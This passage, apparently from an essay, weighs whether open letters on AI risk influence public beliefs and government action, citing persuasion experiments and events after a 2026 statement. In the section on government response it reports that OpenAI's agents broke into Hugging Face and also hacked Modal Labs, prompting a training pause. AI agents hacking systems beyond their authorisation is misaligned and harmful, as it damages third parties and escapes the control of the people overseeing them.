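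The 97% message improved people's estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations. About 63% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had read the message would give a higher estimate than one who had not. The effect on people's own beliefs about climate change was far smaller, between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, or 52–53% by the same comparison. The effect on worry was about the same size and could have been zero. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no difference, and neither message directly increased support for public action.

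An AI letter is at a disadvantage because nobody can honestly put a figure like 97% in it. The strongest claim the 2023 survey supports is that half of the researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Some readers would find this alarming and others reassuring. On the other hand, the climate message worked better on people who had not heard it before, and fewer people know what AI researchers think than what climate scientists think.

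Experts can also lose trust by taking a public position. *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Floyd Zhang told a random half of more than 4,000 Americans about the endorsement for the study *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Among Donald Trump's supporters, those who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were more than a third less likely to request its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden's supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement had changed anyone's view of the candidates.

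A statement on AI risk does not tell people how to vote, so the loss should be smaller, though it could grow if AI policy became a dispute between parties. Organisers therefore have a reason to seek signatories from left and right, as those of the Statement on Superintelligence did, and scientific journals and societies have a reason to be more careful than individual scientists. An individual who signs risks mostly her own reputation, while an editor who endorses something also risks the reputation of everyone who publishes in the journal.

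In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants were much more worried about the present harms.

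The result is good news for signatories who care about both kinds of risk. It doesn't fully settle the complaint, because even if people can worry about both, legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi also tested headlines, not lists of names, so they could not show whether a thousand signatures add anything to the warning.

To test that, researchers would need one group to read a warning with its signatories, a second to read the same warning without them, and a third to read the results of a survey. They would have to question everyone again some weeks later, since most effects of a single message fade. The before-and-after survey at Harvard can't show how an ordinary newspaper reader would react, because its audience already put the risk at about 50%.

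### What happened after the letters

No major laboratory adopted the six-month pause that the signatories of the 2023 letter had requested. In May, during those six months, Google said it was training its next large model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing an existing plan, and in the same remarks he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

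Governments did more, but it is hard to say why. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. The timing alone does not show that the statement caused the summit. Sunak had met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement, and the government's account of that meeting mentioned "existential threats". That private meeting may have mattered more than the three men's signatures.

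There is better evidence for a smaller effect of the pause letter, because the officials involved cited it. In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published their own open letter in response. They called parts of the pause letter alarmist, agreed with its central message that powerful AI needed political attention, and asked for a global summit. They might have asked for a summit anyway, since ChatGPT had already forced them to rethink the Act.

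The same problem is worse for the steps the US government took on AI after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios. Gold reported that Hassabis had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models, with support from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. On the day the statement came out, Altman said in a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development. An official who acted in August had heard about all of this and may also have read the statement.

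Altman said that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The pause came within days of this serious accident. No letter has led any laboratory to pause, including the one that more than 30,000 people signed in 2023.

Someone who wants to know whether the statement mattered can look at what each government step does. An investigation into the break-in, or new rules for testing environments, would be a natural response to the accident alone. A programme to measure how far companies have automated their research, or talks with other countries on how to verify a slowdown, would be much closer to what the signatories asked for. A memo or speech in which an official cites the statement as a reason would be even better evidence.

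Even then, the answer will usually be a probability. Suppose that after the break-in there was a 50% chance that the government would start such a programme without the statement and a 60% chance with it. If the programme starts, and the statement could only have helped, the chance that it would not have started without the statement is 10 / 60, or about 17%. The signatories could be proud of raising the probability by ten percentage points, and a sceptic could still correctly say that the programme would probably have happened anyway.

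A statement can also change people's forecasts without changing events. Daniel Kokotajlo had published rough probabilities for how the world would handle advanced AI, and he became more optimistic on the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, largely because of it. Mowshowitz pointed out that Kokotajlo's revision reflected both that the statement might make a good outcome more likely and that it revealed more than a thousand employees were willing to sign such a text, which had presumably been true the week before.
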